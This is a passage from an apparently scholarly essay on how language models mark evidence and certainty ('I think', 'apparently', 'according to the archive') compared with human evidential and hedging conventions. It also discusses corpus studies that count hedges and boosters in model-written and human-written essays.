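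In De Haan's English example, someone who sees a light in a window can say "John must be at home", "John may be at home" or "John is at home, because the light is on." The evidence is the same each time, so the choice between "must" and "may" can only reflect how strong the speaker considers it. He concludes that "must" expresses a degree of certainty rather than a source. The related Dutch verb *moeten* has developed further, and *Het moet een goede film zijn* can mean either that the speaker has concluded that the film must be good or that other people say it is.

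"Seems", "apparently" and "clearly" can each help to show both what evidence a speaker has for a claim and how sure the speaker is of it, which makes them closer to the Dutch verb *moeten* than to English "must".

Someone might say "Apparently the museum is closed" after a phone call from a friend or after seeing the dark windows. "Apparently" indicates that the speaker's evidence is indirect, but not whether it is a report or an inference. It often also suggests that the speaker won't vouch for the claim. Jiang and Hyland quote a student who wrote that the European single market "will apparently extend our free market economy". Nobody can observe a future effect, so the student had either read this prediction somewhere or doubted it, and the sentence doesn't show which.

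"Seems" usually marks a claim as both inferred and tentative. If a model writes "the bridge seems to have opened in 1931", it may have found two documents that disagree or no documents at all.

"Clearly" can describe perception, as in "you can clearly see the join". In "the policy clearly failed" it is a booster, though it also implies that anyone can see the evidence. When a model writes "clearly" without presenting any evidence, the word still boosts the claim, but the reader has nothing to examine.

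There is experimental evidence that judgements of reliability affect even grammatical evidentials. Turkish has two past-tense endings. Grammars traditionally associate *-DI* with direct evidence and *-mIş* with inference or report. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences in which the information always came from someone else. In one pair of sentences, news about the water supply came from either a municipal text alert or a neighbour. Among completions that used either ending, speakers chose *-DI* 67.7% of the time when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not.

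The speaker had no direct evidence in either condition, so trust in the source must have influenced the choice. Ten language models then filled in a larger set of such sentences. Two shifted in the same direction as the people, one in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no reliable effect or gave too few usable answers.

As Palmer observed, speakers often convey source and certainty with a single marker, which is a reason to record both for each marker rather than treat them as the same thing. A researcher can code "apparently" as marking indirect evidence of an unspecified kind and, usually, lowered commitment. Coding it only as a weakener would omit that the evidence is indirect.

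### What a model has to go on

According to Karakaş and Şimşek, a model's claim can rest on evidence in the input, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference, or nothing at all, which they call unsupported generation. Parametric memory is what training has stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Only some of these sources closely resemble the human types of evidence.

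A language model's closest equivalent to direct perception is an image in the conversation. If a user uploads a photograph of a plaque with "1931" on it, the model can report what is on the plaque. However, it did not see the bridge open and cannot have heard about it from a friend who did.

Speakers of languages with evidentials have made similar decisions about screens. Tariana and Shipibo-Konibo speakers treat what they see on television as seen. A speaker of Lhasa Tibetan who had seen elephants only on television described them with the marker for direct perception. By this standard, a model's description of a photograph counts as visual evidence, although the photograph may be old or edited and the model may misread it.

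**Tool results.** Many chatbots can run other programs, called tools. If a model uses one to count the rows in a spreadsheet, the result is close to direct evidence about the spreadsheet. A search engine is also a tool, but it returns what other people have written. If a model finds a web page that says the bridge opened in 1931, it has direct evidence of what the page says, but only a report of when the bridge opened. Knowing that a claim comes from a tool is therefore not enough to classify it.

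A model has a real source when a user pastes a document into the conversation, or when software searches a collection and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The model's answer can then be a quotation in the linguistic sense. The model may still misquote the text, but a reader who has the document can find the mistake.

Suppose a document states that the railway station opened in 1928 and the bridge three years later. If a model infers the bridge's date and writes "The document says that the bridge opened in 1931", it presents an inference as something the document states. This inference is harmless, but one that depends on a hidden assumption may not be, and readers who believe the document states the claim will not look for the assumption.

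**Training.** Without a document, an image or a tool result, the date has to come from what the model learned in training. Thousands of texts may each have changed the parameters slightly, and the model normally keeps no record of which text contributed what. People are in a similar position with facts such as "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden", which Kittilä calls general knowledge. Speakers are certain of these facts and can state them at any time without outside evidence. They don't need to specify the original source, and sometimes they can't. In Turkish, speakers stop using the non-firsthand form for a reported fact once it has become part of their general knowledge. General knowledge can also be wrong, as in Kittilä's example of someone who is sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

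The comparison with people works for well-known facts, but Kittilä's definition requires the speaker to be certain. A model can give an opening date for an obscure bridge just as fluently, then give a different date when someone repeats the question. This is unsupported generation, or close to it. No human evidential fits it well, because human languages developed for speakers who usually have some basis for what they report, even if it is only a guess they know to be a guess.

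Even facts that a model did learn from texts can reasonably be labeled in more than one way. Tariana speakers use the assumed form for what they have read, treating it as generally available knowledge. Shipibo-Konibo speakers prefer the reported form for what they have read in a book or newspaper. The Shipibo-Konibo convention would suit cases where a model can reproduce a famous passage and name its author. The Tariana convention fits better for the much larger body of facts whose origin is lost.

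Frajzyngier's ranking of evidence, which puts quotation at the bottom, below inference, doesn't apply to models. A date that a model quotes from an archive record in the conversation usually deserves more trust than one it produces from training alone, because the reader can check the record and the model doesn't have to rely on its parameters for the date.

One sentence can also mix sources. Aikhenvald describes a speaker of Jarawara, another Brazilian language, who talked about seeing the place where another group had reportedly camped. He used the eyewitness form on the verb because he had seen the place himself, and the reported form on the words for the old camp because he knew about the camp only from others. A model that looks at a photograph and writes "This stone bridge opened in 1931" may be taking "stone" from the image and "1931" from training. English grammar doesn't require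 the writer to mark the change of source, and models often don't.

### Five common phrases

Chatbots use a few stock phrases to indicate where a claim comes from, and these phrases differ widely in what they commit the model to.

| Phrase | What kind of statement it is | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The document you shared says" | quotation from a text in the conversation | the wording of the document |
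| "According to the archive" | quotation, with or without a text at hand | the archive's record, if there is one |
| "Studies show" | hearsay with an unnamed source | nothing, until the model names a study |
| "Based on my training data" | a reference to everything the model learned | nothing specific |
| "As of my last update" | a time limit rather than a source | whether anything has changed since |

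"The document you shared says" is the most informative of these. It commits the model to describing the document accurately but leaves open whether the document is right. "According to the archive" has the same form, and both are what Prince and colleagues call attribution shields. But the archive's record may not be in the conversation, and readers can't tell from the phrase whether it is.

"Studies show" has the same structure as "they say", and neither phrase identifies a source that a reader could consult. But "they say" tends to sound doubtful in English, whereas "studies show" invokes the authority of science. A coder who classified the phrases by their effect on commitment would therefore put them in opposite groups.

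"Based on my training data" is true of nearly everything a model writes without a document or a tool, so attaching it to one claim doesn't distinguish that claim from the rest. At best, the phrase indicates that the model hasn't looked anything up, which is useful to know in a conversation where some answers come from a search. Even this can be wrong, since a model may have learned the phrase from sample answers and may use it after a search. The phrase also doesn't mean that the model has checked the claim against its training data, because a model answering from its parameters alone has no access to those texts.

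"As of my last update" refers to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The phrase is a useful warning in an answer about who is mayor, because the office may have changed hands, but it makes no difference to the statement that a bridge opened in 1931. Kittilä notes that general knowledge is more stable than other kinds of information, and that speakers can rely on it until they find evidence to the contrary. A model without a search tool can't find evidence from after its cutoff, so it keeps presenting a fact from its training data as true even if the fact has since changed.

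A model's knowledge cutoff is less exact than it sounds. People continue to write about an event for years, so a model will usually have seen less about the last few months before its cutoff than about earlier periods. Unless the developer states the cutoff in the model's instructions, the model also has to produce the date from its training, and can get it wrong.

### Naming a source without consulting it

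Suppose a model with no document or search tool writes "According to the city archive, the bridge opened in 1931." This is arguably a false evidential. Readers will assume that either the model or the writer of a text it learned from has looked at the archive's record, but perhaps nobody has. Even if the date is right, they will think it better supported than it is. Aikhenvald counts it as lying when people do this deliberately. A model's attribution can be wrong without any intent to deceive. The model may have written "according to the city archive" because those words often accompany dates in local histories.

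One can also defend the sentence as a report of common knowledge. People say "according to Darwin, species change through natural selection" without having read Darwin, and nobody accuses them of inventing evidence. On this reading, "according to X" is a claim about what X holds, and it is correct if X does hold it. "I checked the archive" is different because it is a claim about what the speaker has done. The model might have learned the archive's date from several local histories that cited it, in which case it could be right about what the record contains without being able to name the histories.

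The common-knowledge defence works for Darwin because the attribution itself is common knowledge, and a model has learned from a great many texts that connect him with natural selection. The defence is much weaker for a small city's archive, which few texts may mention. Kittilä's account of general knowledge also counts against it, because speakers with general knowledge typically leave the source out. A speaker who adds a specific source claims to have more than general knowledge, and needs to have it. Citing an unconsulted source is therefore acceptable when the attribution is widely known, but citing an obscure one is better described as a false evidential unless the model learned the attribution from a text.

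Readers usually can't tell from the wording which case they have, but they can ask who says so, as the Wanka Quechua speaker did. A model with a search tool can look for the record and quote it, while one without can only generate more text from the same parameters. If the model without a search tool gives a shelf number and a clerk's name, those details need checking as much as the date did.

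## "I think", "I believe" and "I know": first-person verbs from a speaker without a settled mind

A reader who doubts "According to the city archive, the bridge opened in 1931" can check the archive, but "I think the bridge opened in 1931" names no source to check. It looks like a report of a thought, and if language models don't have thoughts, that report is false every time a model makes it, even if the date is right.

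Before chatbots existed, philosophers were already asking whether "I think" is a report at all. Someone who says "It's Tuesday, I think" is telling you that it's Tuesday and warning you to check if it matters, not reporting that they are thinking about Tuesday. Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, argued that a family of verbs works this way.

### Signals and descriptions

Urmson identified these verbs by their grammar. You can say "I suppose that your house is very old", but you can also move the verb to the middle ("your house is, I suppose, very old") or to the end with almost no change in meaning. "Know", "believe", "guess", "admit", "conclude" and "regret" can move in the same way, and he called them all parenthetical verbs. They differ from verbs that describe what is going on in someone's mind, such as "ponder". You can say "I am pondering a problem", but nobody says "I am knowing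 that it will rain."

Urmson's best argument compares "I regret" with "I am miserable". "I am miserable because he is unwell" describes a state of mind and gives its cause. "I regret because he is unwell" is absurd, he explains, because "I regret" doesn't describe anything that could have a cause. He imagines a wartime messenger who has to tell a mother that her son is dead and begins with "I regret" to avoid sounding callous. Messengers who do this regularly may feel very little, but Urmson didn't consider them hypocrites. The phrase properly marks the news as sad even if the speaker feels nothing.

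Speakers use "I think" and "I believe" to show how strong their evidence is. If you say "I think this is the right road", you are saying that it is the right road while letting the other person know that you have little evidence. Urmson arranged "know", "believe", "suspect" and "guess" on a scale from the most reliable claims to the least. He also paired "I know" with the adverb "certainly" and "I believe" with "probably". He compared the verbs to stage directions such as "in a confident tone", which help people understand a line without being part of it.

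"I believe in free trade" does describe the speaker, and it contains no separate claim for "I believe" to qualify. Urmson also treated "I can't help believing it" as a piece of psychological history, since people say it about beliefs they no longer consider reasonable. A chatbot that writes "I believe in honesty" or "I spent a long time thinking about this" is also making a claim about itself, and Urmson's account gives no reason to excuse that claim if it is false.

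Parenthetical verbs soften a claim without cancelling it. "I guess it was Mrs Jones who called" still implies that it was Mrs Jones and that it is reasonable to say so. Urmson thought that ordinary statements carry both implications. Someone who announces that the King is visiting Oxford tomorrow, and then admits to having no reason for saying so, has broken a basic convention of conversation. A listener who hears "I think" can ask "why?" and expect to hear the evidence.

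Speranza (2012), in *grice and urmson 27*, an annotated copy of the paper, adds that the philosopher Paul Grice would say speakers express a belief in such cases rather than imply it. If that is right, "The bridge opened in 1931" expresses a belief as much as "I think the bridge opened in 1931" does. Deleting "I think" from a model's answers would therefore not remove the question of whether the model has beliefs.

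### What "I know" takes for granted

"I know" is the only phrase on Urmson's scale with a factive verb, one that speakers use when they take the truth of what follows for granted. In their 1970 linguistics paper *Fact*, Kiparsky and Kiparsky compared "I regret that it is raining" with "I suppose that it is raining". Only the first speaker takes the rain for granted and comments on it, so "regret" is factive, while verbs like "suppose" and "believe" are non-factive. "Know" and "realize" are factive in meaning, but they fail some of the grammatical tests for the class. For example, English speakers don't say "I know the fact that John is here."

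The negation test separates what a sentence asserts from what it takes for granted. Negating a sentence reverses the assertion and leaves the rest alone. Here is the test applied to the date of the bridge:

| Sentence | Negated sentence | Does the negated sentence still take 1931 for granted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada knows that it opened in 1931 | Ada doesn't know that it opened in 1931 | yes |
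| Ada realizes that it opened in 1931 | Ada doesn't realize that it opened in 1931 | yes |
| Ada believes that it opened in 1931 | Ada doesn't believe that it opened in 1931 | no |
| Ada is certain that it opened in 1931 | Ada isn't certain that it opened in 1931 | no |

The last row shows how a factive verb differs from a booster. If the bridge opened in 1934, Ada can still be certain that it opened in 1931, but she can't know it. In that case, a model that writes "I know it opened in 1931" makes a false claim about its own knowledge as well as about the bridge.

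The table uses Ada because the test doesn't work reliably with "I". "I don't realize that he has gone away" is contradictory because the speaker denies being aware of something the sentence presupposes. "I don't know that this isn't our car" is natural, but it expresses doubt about the claim rather than presupposing it. A program that looked up "know" in a list of factive verbs would wrongly treat the claim as presupposed.

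When a chatbot writes "I don't know when the bridge opened", it makes no claim about the year but assumes that the bridge exists and has opened. If a user asks about a bridge that nobody ever built, this answer wrongly implies that the bridge is real. Similarly, if a user gives a false date and the chatbot replies "I didn't know that", it accepts the date as true.

Machine-learning papers have not always distinguished these verbs. Ulmer and colleagues list "think" and "believe" with "notice" as factive verbs, but only "notice" passes the negation test. Zhou and colleagues, in *Navigating the Grey Area*, follow the linguists and count nearly all of their factive phrases as strengtheners. Their one exception, "I vaguely remember it's", shows that a factive phrase can express doubt, because "remember" takes the answer for granted while "vaguely" makes the speaker sound unsure.

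The boundary may also be less sharp than it looks in the table. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser found that supposedly factive verbs differ more among themselves than linguists had assumed, and their experiments gave little support for a strict division into two classes. Each "yes" and "no" is therefore better treated as a tendency.

### Two readings of a model's "I think"

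Suppose a model writes "I think the bridge opened in 1931." If "I think" describes a belief, it is true only if the model has that belief, regardless of when the bridge opened. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot with beliefs could hardly have first-person beliefs, because the chatbot produces "I" as a result of training on text full of first-person language and lacks the self-awareness to keep track of what "I" refers to. On this view, a model's "I think" can't accurately describe its own beliefs.

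Urmson's paper contains a less demanding notion of belief. Smith, who has learned that the trains have stopped, sees Jones making his usual morning dash to the station and says, "Jones believes that the trains are working." Jones has probably not considered the matter, but he is acting as a person would who had looked at the evidence and concluded that the trains were running. A model could have beliefs in this sense. If it gives 1931 as the date, works out the bridge's age from that year and puts the year in a table, it is acting as if it believed the date.

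A model that answers 1931 eleven times out of twenty and 1934 the other nine times is not acting consistently as if either date were right, so it is hard to see which belief its "I think" could describe. People waver too, but a person who said 1931 this morning will usually remember it and either stick to it or change their mind. Unless a developer has given the model some memory of earlier conversations, nothing keeps its answers consistent from one conversation to the next. Urmson also held that when "believe" describes how someone behaves, people can't use it about themselves in the present. An observer might therefore be right to say that a model believes a date, even though the model's own "I believe" doesn't describe that belief.

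If "I think" only shows readers how far to rely on a claim, a model can use it without having an inner life, provided the phrase is dependably linked to how often the model is right. Suppose a model's dates are correct in 95% of plain statements, 70% of answers with "I think" and 40% of answers with "I'd guess" (invented figures). A reader who knew these rates could use the phrases much as Urmson's listeners do. The rates would have to hold across subjects, because "I think" is a poor guide if answers containing it are right 85% of the time in history and 30% in chemistry. The model would also have to use the phrase selectively, rather than in front of every answer.

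A model could satisfy either reading without satisfying the other. It could faithfully describe real beliefs and still mislead its readers because most of those beliefs were wrong, and a model with no beliefs could still guide its readers very well.

Some philosophers of assertion argue that chatbots can't assert anything, because assertion requires beliefs and intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a possible reply: call the output "quasi-assertion" and ask what difference the missing beliefs and intentions make. The beliefs behind a statement may play no part in how listeners gain knowledge from it. For example, an airport loudspeaker announcement is just as useful to passengers if a computer makes it.

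In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how the ability to assert develops. They reject the views that a chatbot makes assertions as someone else's proxy and that its assertions are a kind of fiction. If a model's plain statements are only proto-assertions, "I think" has less commitment to reduce. Readers could still use the phrase to identify which statements to check.

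### Who pays for a wrong "I think"?

A weakness of reading these verbs as guides to how much to rely on a claim is that people keep to Urmson's scale partly because they lose credibility when they say "I know" and are wrong. A chatbot does not face that loss.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, states the problem in terms from the philosopher Robert Brandom. The strength of a speaker's commitment should match the speaker's entitlements, or grounds for the claim. When a claim is stronger than its grounds, readers treat it as settled and draw further conclusions from it, and the speaker never has to answer for those conclusions.

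Bakhshi also looked for "performed hesitancy", wording that sounds uncertain but lacks the features that tie a claim to evidence. The comparison covered 75 argumentative texts by four recent models and 150 by human authors, half of them experts. The models' texts had 0.114 such phrases per sentence, against 0.057 for the experts and 0.058 for the other human authors. This suggests that the models use hesitant phrasing out of habit, which would weaken any link between such phrases and accuracy. The study doesn't measure that link, because its labels depend on the wording and not on whether a model was unsure. A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not formally check them against human judgements. The prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it.

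A defender of the view that a model's "I think" guides reliance can compare the model to a thermometer. We rely on a thermometer because somebody tested it, even though it faces no consequences for a wrong reading. Developers could test a model's "I think" in the same way and retrain the model if the phrase turned out to be uninformative.

I find this reply convincing for the kinds of question that the developers have tested.

 

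A surveyor who would be embarrassed by a wrong figure has a reason to be careful even about a type of bridge nobody has asked her about before. But testing a model's use of "I think" on ten thousand trivia questions doesn't show whether it will use the phrase reliably on a legal question, or whether the next version will. Asking the model "why do you think so?" may not help either, because the reason it gives may have no connection with whatever led it to write "I think".

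### Should a model sound like a person?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate human uncertainty language to a degree, a principle they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They observe that people already treat conversational systems somewhat like people, which is probably unavoidable. Readers will interpret a model's "I think" by human conventions, so it is safer if the model follows those conventions. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't want models to seem more human than they do now.

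They most want models to copy people's consistency. Each person tends to use uncertainty words in a stable way, and a model should likewise use similar expressions for similarly likely claims. It should also consider what the user already knows and explain why it is unsure. "I think it opened in 1931, but the two documents you shared disagree" is more useful than "I think" alone.

This is a proposal for future models rather than a defence of current ones. In their role-play experiment, how well the markers matched correct answers changed drastically between settings, even though the questions were identical.

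The opposing worry is that first-person wording invites readers to credit the model with a mind. *Chatbot apologies* quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan on the compelling illusion of being in the presence of a thinking creature when talking with a chatbot. A reader under that illusion may read too much into "I think", for example by expecting the model to notice if it contradicts itself tomorrow. Ulmer and colleagues partly agree. People normally protect themselves from bad information by judging the speaker as well as the claim, but they can't judge a system well when its workings are hidden from them.

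One compromise is to replace the verb with the adverb Urmson pairs with it. "It probably opened in 1931" gives nearly the same guidance as "I believe it opened in 1931", without the "I". But the adverbs, as Urmson noticed, are more impersonal. "Admittedly" suggests that anyone would concede the point, not just the speaker. "Probably" may similarly suggest that there is public evidence for the date, when the model has only its training to go on. Ulmer and colleagues cite a study by Løhre and Teigen which found that "It is 60% certain" seems more trustworthy than "I am 60% certain", but less agreeable and engaging. If the same is true of verbal hedges from chatbots, removing the "I" could make readers trust a doubtful date more.

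An experiment could test much of this by showing people equally accurate answers with "I think", with "probably" and with no marker, then recording which answers they relied on and whether they credited the model with a mind. The case for imitation would be much weaker if the human-like wording didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or if no training could make a model use it consistently. Critics would have little reason to single out first-person verbs if people credited the model with a mind no more often after reading "I think" than after reading "probably".

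Neither result would satisfy someone who takes "I think" to describe a belief, and so considers it false from a speaker without beliefs, even when it misleads nobody. That person needs evidence about the model itself. On Urmson's less demanding notion of belief, it would count in the model's favour if it kept to 1931 as the bridge's date when users rephrased the question, and used that date in later calculations. This would not meet the standard in *Chatbot apologies*, because a model can be consistent about a bridge without having any beliefs about itself.

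## Coding model text with linguists' categories: what the counts show and miss

To sort the markers in hundreds of essays, researchers need a list of words to search for, a category for each word and a rule for which matches to keep. Linguists call this process coding. They drew most of their word lists from human academic writing, so a count of markers in a chatbot's essays depends on the list as well as on the chatbot.

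### GPT-4 and the British students

Jiang and Hyland took 145 argumentative essays by British university students from an existing collection and had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write another 145 on the same topics, such as fox hunting, boxing and the lottery. They searched both sets for 140 stance markers from Hyland's earlier research, then read every match in context and kept only those that expressed the writer's stance, leaving out "may" where it gives permission, for example. Both coded a 10% sample, with 96% agreement.

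| Markers per 1,000 words | GPT-4 essays | Student essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers ("unfortunately") | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention ("I", "me") | 0.08 | 3.20 |

GPT-4 used both hedges and boosters about a third as often as the students. Both sets of essays contain a little over two hedges for every booster, so GPT-4's lower hedge count doesn't make its essays more confident on balance. It made more of its claims with neither a hedge nor a booster. It also wrote "I" only once in nearly 73,000 words, while the students wrote it 243 times.

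The word "would" accounts for more than half of the gap in hedges. The students used it 599 times and GPT-4 used it 18 times. Without "would", the rates are 13.58 for the students and 7.21 for GPT-4, so the students still hedged almost twice as often. But counting "would" as a hedge is questionable. One student wrote that if boxing were banned, "not only would many people lose their job" but the sport would go "back street". Here "would" describes the result of an imagined ban, and the student may have been sure of that result. Students are likely to write sentences like this in essays about banning things, so part of the gap may come from how often they imagined a ban.

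"Must" has the opposite effect on the boosters. It occurs 83 times in GPT-4's essays and 84 times in the students', but it makes up 37% of GPT-4's boosters and only 11% of the students'. The word can express a confident conclusion, as in "There must be some genetic influence", or call for action, as in "the government must act". If the count includes the second use, GPT-4's booster rate partly measures how often it calls for action. Without "must", the rates are 1.91 for GPT-4 and 8.80 for the students, a wider gap than when it is included.

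GPT-4's most frequent hedge was "often", with 125 uses against the students' 49. A writer can be completely certain that "ministers often ignore reports", even when "ministers ignore reports" would be too sweeping. "Often" changes the content of a claim, as an approximator does. GPT-4 also used "argue" 50 times, slightly more than the students. Since it wrote "I" only once, nearly all of these uses must have had another subject, as in "critics argue" or "one could argue". "Critics argue" is an attribution shield. Much of the GPT-4 hedging counted in the table may therefore express no doubt on GPT-4's part.

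Reading every match removes false ones, but it can't find markers that are missing from the list. The 96% agreement isn't quite as strong as it sounds, because two people who each accepted 90% of the matches at random would still agree on about 82%. Jiang and Hyland conclude that the students used a wider range of hedges, and their appendix lists 59 different ones for the students and 31 for GPT-4. Some of that difference is expected, because the students' 1,659 matches will usually include more rare words than GPT-4's 543.

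### How far the result carries

The prompt told GPT-4 that it was "an expert in academic writing" and asked for persuasive essays. An expert writing to persuade might well leave out "in my opinion". Ulmer and colleagues found that assigned roles change how often models express uncertainty, so the low counts may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Jiang and Hyland attribute the low counts to how ChatGPT predicts likely words, but they didn't test whether a different role would change them.

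The students are also an unusual baseline because, as Jiang and Hyland point out, they used far more stance markers than appear in published research articles, perhaps because inexperienced writers overuse them. GPT-4 used fewer than appear in those articles, so a comparison with professional writers would have shown a smaller gap.

Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, applied Hyland's wider metadiscourse scheme and found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in human essays. This result doesn't extend to every kind of writing. Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, used the same scheme on 100 articles by ChatGPT and 100 by people, and found that hedges and boosters were predominant in both. Research articles have strong conventions about hedging, which a model can learn from its training text.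 The ChatGPT articles still lacked self-mentions such as "I", so the lack of self-mentions is a more consistent finding than the lower use of hedges and boosters.

Shalevska, in *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing*, searched 100 essays by the older ChatGPT-3.5 and 100 by people for five hedges and five boosters. The model's essays had 5.39 hedges per 1,000 words and the human essays 3.86, but the model's higher rate depends on the word "may". The model wrote it 134 times, in sentences such as "Couples may be less inclined to stay in unfulfilling or unhappy relationships." Without "may", the model's rate drops to 0.85 and the human rate to 2.43. Shalevska found none of the five boosters in the model's essays.

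### The lists disagree

Two other studies give their full lists of hedges and boosters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses a short list to measure how confidently models explain their verdicts on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) looks for the influence of language models on academic prose, so it examines published papers rather than generated text. It counts how often 57 hedges and 41 boosters appear in 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction.

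The four lists classify some common words very differently (a dash means that the word isn't on the list of hedges or boosters):

| Word | Jiang and Hyland | Shalevska | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Kosch and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "believe" | booster | – | – | hedge |
| "think" | booster | – | – | – |
| "claim" | hedge | booster | – | – |
| "would" | hedge | – | – | – |
| "often", "suggest" | hedge | – | – | hedge |
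| "about" | hedge | – | – | – |
| "around" | hedge | – | – | hedge |
| "essential" | attitude marker | – | – | booster |
| "clearly" | booster | booster | booster | booster |

One list classes "believe" as a booster and another as a hedge. Both can be right because, as Urmson noticed, "I believe in free trade" doesn't work like the "I believe" that qualifies a claim. The choice has little effect on Jiang and Hyland's comparison of students with GPT-4. Moving "think" and "believe" from boosters to hedges raises the students' hedges to 23.07 per 1,000 words and GPT-4's to 7.54.

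Their published frequencies also allow a recount of the essays with the two shorter lists, excluding "seem", for which they give no figures.

| List used on the same essays | Hedges, GPT-4 | Hedges, students | Boosters, GPT-4 | Boosters, students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and Hyland | 7.46 | 21.25 | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 3.46 | 7.38 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shalevska | 3.17 | 5.87 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

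(The last column may be slightly low, because the 24 student uses of "obvious" seem to include some of "obviously".)

The students hedge more than GPT-4 on every list, so the choice of which hedges to count can't alone explain why Shalevska found the opposite. Differences in the model, the prompts or the human writers must also have contributed.

She probably found no boosters because of the words on her list. GPT-4 never used "clearly", "definitely", "certainly" or "obviously" in the essays Jiang and Hyland studied either, yet they counted 222 boosters, including "must", "establish", "clear" and "demonstrate". A search for a few emphatic adverbs would have missed nearly all of these.

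A longer list introduces other errors. A search with Jiang and Hyland's list would find two boosters, "sure" and "think", in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", a phrase Fein and colleagues used to test reward models. A person checking the matches would presumably reject "sure". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list contains none of these words, and they acknowledge that it only partly captures hedges of several words. Their search also matches any word that begins with "appear", so it would count "appearance" as a hedge in a dispute about someone's looks.

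Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the availability of a marker rather than its function, and that they count a hedge inside a quotation the same as one in a paper's own prose. This may do little harm when comparing thousands of similar papers from different years, provided the share of false matches stays about the same. It is a serious problem when comparing model text with human text, because models and people may use the same word for different purposes.

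van Nuenen and Sachdeva dealt with this by checking words in the models' own text. They had considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, and read 200 random examples. Two-thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset", and none was a hedge. They dropped all three words. They also dropped "would" and "should", which in these explanations mostly concerned obligations and imagined situations.

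A short list works well for their main comparison because they had each model judge the same dispute in different wordings, which kept the topic and the kind of text the same. The explanations contained fewer hedges and more boosters when the story was in the third person instead of the first. This is good evidence that presentation affects how confident a model sounds, but it doesn't show whether the model was any surer of its verdict.

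### One sentence, three schemes

These choices affect how the sentence about the bridge is coded: "I think the bridge is about 270 metres long; according to the city archive it probably opened in 1931, and it is certainly the oldest in the region." The next table shows its coding under the scheme of Prince and colleagues, under Hyland's stance markers as Jiang and Hyland apply them, and under a two-way division into hedges and boosters that uses van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list.

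| Words | Prince and colleagues | Hyland's stance markers | Two-way division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I think" | plausibility shield | self-mention ("I") and booster ("think") | not counted |
| "about" | approximator | hedge | not counted |
| "according to the city archive" | attribution shield | not counted | not counted |
| "probably" | plausibility shield | hedge | hedge |
| "certainly" | no category | booster | booster |

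The scheme of Prince and colleagues separates the rounded figure from the speaker's doubt. But it was made for hedges and has no category for "certainly", so the coded sentence looks more cautious than it is. It also classes both "probably" and the reference to the archive as shields, even though an archive record might be the best reason to believe the date.

Hyland puts "I think" in the same category as "certainly", and "about" in the same category as "probably". A model that often rounds figures would therefore look like one that often expresses doubt. The count also leaves out references to sources, such as an archive, because Hyland's stance markers don't include evidentials.

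The two-way division loses the most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculate a net score:

net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

The sentence has 28 words, one booster and one hedge, so its score is (1 − 1) ÷ 28 × 100 = 0. If you delete all five markers, the score is still 0. The hedge on the date cancels out the booster on the bridge's age, although these are separate claims and either could be wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva label "seem" and "appear" as evidential verbs and "clearly" and "obviously" as evidential emphasis, but these labels don't affect the score, so "seem" counts the same as "perhaps".

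A longer list would catch "I think" and "about", but the reference to the archive would still have to be counted as either a hedge or a booster. It would be better to code each claim separately. The claim about length has a rounded figure and a hedge, the claim about the date has a named source and a hedge, and the claim about age has a booster. A researcher could then check each claim and judge whether its markers were appropriate. This takes more work than counting words, and someone has to decide what each marker applies to, which is hard when the marker is ambiguous, as "probably" is here.

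### Genuine and performed hedges

Bakhshi found about twice as much performed hesitancy in model text as in text by experts or other human writers. This finding depends on a scheme for separating performed hesitancy from genuine epistemic marking. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

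The scheme has three levels. The first covers rhetorical devices, such as a run of three parallel phrases, and the third covers the structure of the whole argument, such as whether it ends by leaving the question open. Epistemic markers form the second level. Genuine markers include "may" and "probably", phrases that limit the evidence ("judging by the biopsy results"), and evidentials such as "we measured" and "suggests". Performed markers are of two types:

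- **Complexity tokens** call something complicated without identifying what is uncertain, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers".
- **Meta-epistemic gestures** mention a condition or a point of view without specifying it, as in "From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible."

Bakhshi combines the counts in two main measures. If g is the number of genuine markers per sentence, p the number of performed markers and r the number of rhetorical devices, then

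genuine-to-performed ratio = g ÷ (p + 1)

form-meaning divergence = r × p ÷ (g + 1)

According to Bakhshi, a ratio above 1 means that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. The averages contradict this:

| | Experts | Other human writers | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine markers per sentence (g) | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence (p) | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
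| Published ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Genuine share of all markers, g ÷ (g + p) | 83% | 76% | 68% |

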